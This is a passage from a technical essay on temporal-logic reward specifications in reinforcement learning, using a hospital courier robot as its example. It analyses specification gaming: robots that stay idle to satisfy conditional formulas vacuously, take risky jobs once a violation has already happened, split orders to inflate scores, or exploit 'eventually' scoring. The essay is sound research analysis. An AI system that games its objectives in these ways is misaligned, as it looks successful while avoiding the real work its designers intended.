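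The last column is the satisfaction probability of φ ∧ F accept, which equals the conditional score multiplied by the share of shifts with an accepted job. This objective favours accepting every job, including heavy parcels, on which the robot has a collision 40% of the time. If the hospital wants the robot to take light parcels and leave heavy ones to staff, none of the three objectives singles out that policy. The engineer has to write the distinction into the propositions, for example by requiring only light parcels.

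### Ranking policies that satisfy the formula

A lexicographic objective ranks policies by one measure and uses a second only to break ties, as Shah and colleagues do with P_sat and a reward. If the second measure is the number of deliveries and work adds no risk, the objective selects the courier that delivers most. But if each job carries a 5% collision risk, the parked courier is strictly best on the first measure, so the number of deliveries has no effect.

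Some tolerance on the first measure helps. If the engineer accepts any policy with a P_sat of at least 0.95, the robot may take one job. But suppose it can continue working after a collision. Once it has violated φ, it has nothing more to lose, so it takes all nine remaining jobs. Its P_sat is still 0.95, and its expected deliveries rise from 0.95 to

0.95 + 0.05 × 9 × 0.95 ≈ 1.38

This courier makes most of its deliveries on shifts when it has just hit something. The engineer can prevent this by counting deliveries only on shifts that satisfy φ. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a comparable rule, in which the monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the trace once an agent violates a safety formula.

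If the engineer ranks behaviors by the number of obligations fulfilled, a robot would get ten points for accepting ten jobs and making one delivery that fulfills them all. Counting deliveries instead avoids this, but a robot that can split one order into ten parcels could still inflate its score.

An engineer can also train several policies and, as Bacchiani advises, keep one that exercises the clause if it performs as well as the others. At the rates in the FrozenLake experiment, a 95% chance of getting at least one such policy would take 24 runs with the sparse acceptance reward, but only five with the shaped reward.

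### Graded satisfaction

Graded logics replace true and false with a score, so an agent can earn partial credit. Adalat and Belardinelli use scores from 0 to 1. Negation turns a score p into 1 − p, "and" takes the lower of two scores, "always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" takes the highest. An implication a → b therefore scores max(1 − a, b).

If the courier robot accepts no jobs, a is 0 at every step and the implication gets the full score of 1. If it accepts a job and carries the parcel nine-tenths of the way, and the engineer scores deliver at 0.9 for this, the implication scores only 0.9. Grading φ therefore ranks an almost complete delivery below no attempt.

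Grading φ ∧ F deliver ranks the outcomes more usefully, with 0 for the parked robot, 0.9 for the near miss and 1 for the delivery. It also gives an untrained robot partial scores to improve on. But "eventually" takes the best score from any point in the run, so a robot could carry the parcel to the ward door, bring it back and still get 0.9.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded rewards with true-or-false ones in 12 environments, using a measure of task completion that the agent never saw during training. Some of the results were:

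| Environment | True or false | Graded | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 4.84% | 94.77% | 99.07% |
| Pendulum | 45.03% | 72.11% | 74.39% |
| Taxi | 46.50% | 52.76% | 71.19% |
| Sokoban | 52.00% | 53.15% | 50.23% |
| Frozen Lake | 62.16% | 58.96% | 58.86% |

The graded reward did better than the true-or-false one in 11 environments, though often only slightly, but not in Frozen Lake. The experiments show that partial credit can help an agent learn a task that the formula already requires, but they didn't measure whether any clause held vacuously.

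### Measured effects of stronger specifications

Bacchiani's control experiment in FrozenLake comes closest to a direct test of requiring the trigger. All 50 agents visited `act` when the objective required it, compared with 6 of 50 under the same kind of reward when the visit was optional. The requirement worked on this small grid, where the visit had no downside. The experiment doesn't show whether agents would respond the same way if the visit were risky.

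In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2026) tested AutoSpec, a program that strengthens specifications during training. It uses the language SpectRL, which builds tasks from goals to achieve, conditions to maintain, sequences and alternatives. SpectRL has no conditional requirements, so an engineer can't write φ in it. The courier's task would become "achieve holding a parcel, then achieve delivery, while ensuring no collision", which a parked robot doesn't satisfy.

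AutoSpec splits a task into stages and trains a policy for each. If a stage succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec uses recorded attempts to change its specification. Every trace that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the original. In tests designed around particular problems, the satisfaction probability changed as follows:

| Change to the specification | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a trap from the target region | 15% | 85% |
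| Exclude a dangerous passage | 30% | 75% |
| Add a waypoint on a long route | 20% | 90% |
| Keep only promising starting states | 40% | 80% |

On randomly generated maps with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to about 60%. Average run time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds because the program trained four to seven additional stages.

These changes help with specifications that are hard to learn, but they don't fix specifications that are easy to satisfy without doing the work. The last change could even hide a form of avoidance. If the courier's engineer dropped every starting state with a heavy parcel, the success rate would rise partly because the hard cases were no longer counted.

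AutoSpec also needs successful attempts to learn from. When Ambadkar and colleagues combined it with a learning algorithm that never completed the later stages, it couldn't refine those stages. A similar program for φ would find plenty of successful attempts, but most might be shifts on which the robot did nothing, so the refined specification could steer the robot even more firmly towards its dock.

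### The cost of a rarer reward

Stronger specifications make success rarer early in training. An untrained courier that completes 20% of its jobs can satisfy φ on every shift by refusing every job. With a quota of one job, it succeeds on at most 20% of shifts. A quota of three lowers this to 0.8%, and a quota of ten lowers it to about one shift in ten million. A robot that never succeeds gets no guidance from a sparse acceptance reward, so training could leave it as idle as before.

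Potential-based shaping can help, as it did in Bacchiani's two larger grids, where the sparse reward always failed. Shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so the engineer can keep the stronger formula and still give the agent feedback before it completes the task.

Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, tested another approach on simulated driving tasks in a car park, with 20 runs per method. They reused each recorded attempt in two ways:

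- They replayed it as if the agent had been at a different stage of the task, so that one drive could teach the agent about several stages.
- They treated the state that the agent had reached as if it had been the goal, so that a failed attempt became a successful example of something else.

The two techniques together learned the hardest of the four tasks, but the standard learning algorithm and each technique by itself never found a successful policy for it.
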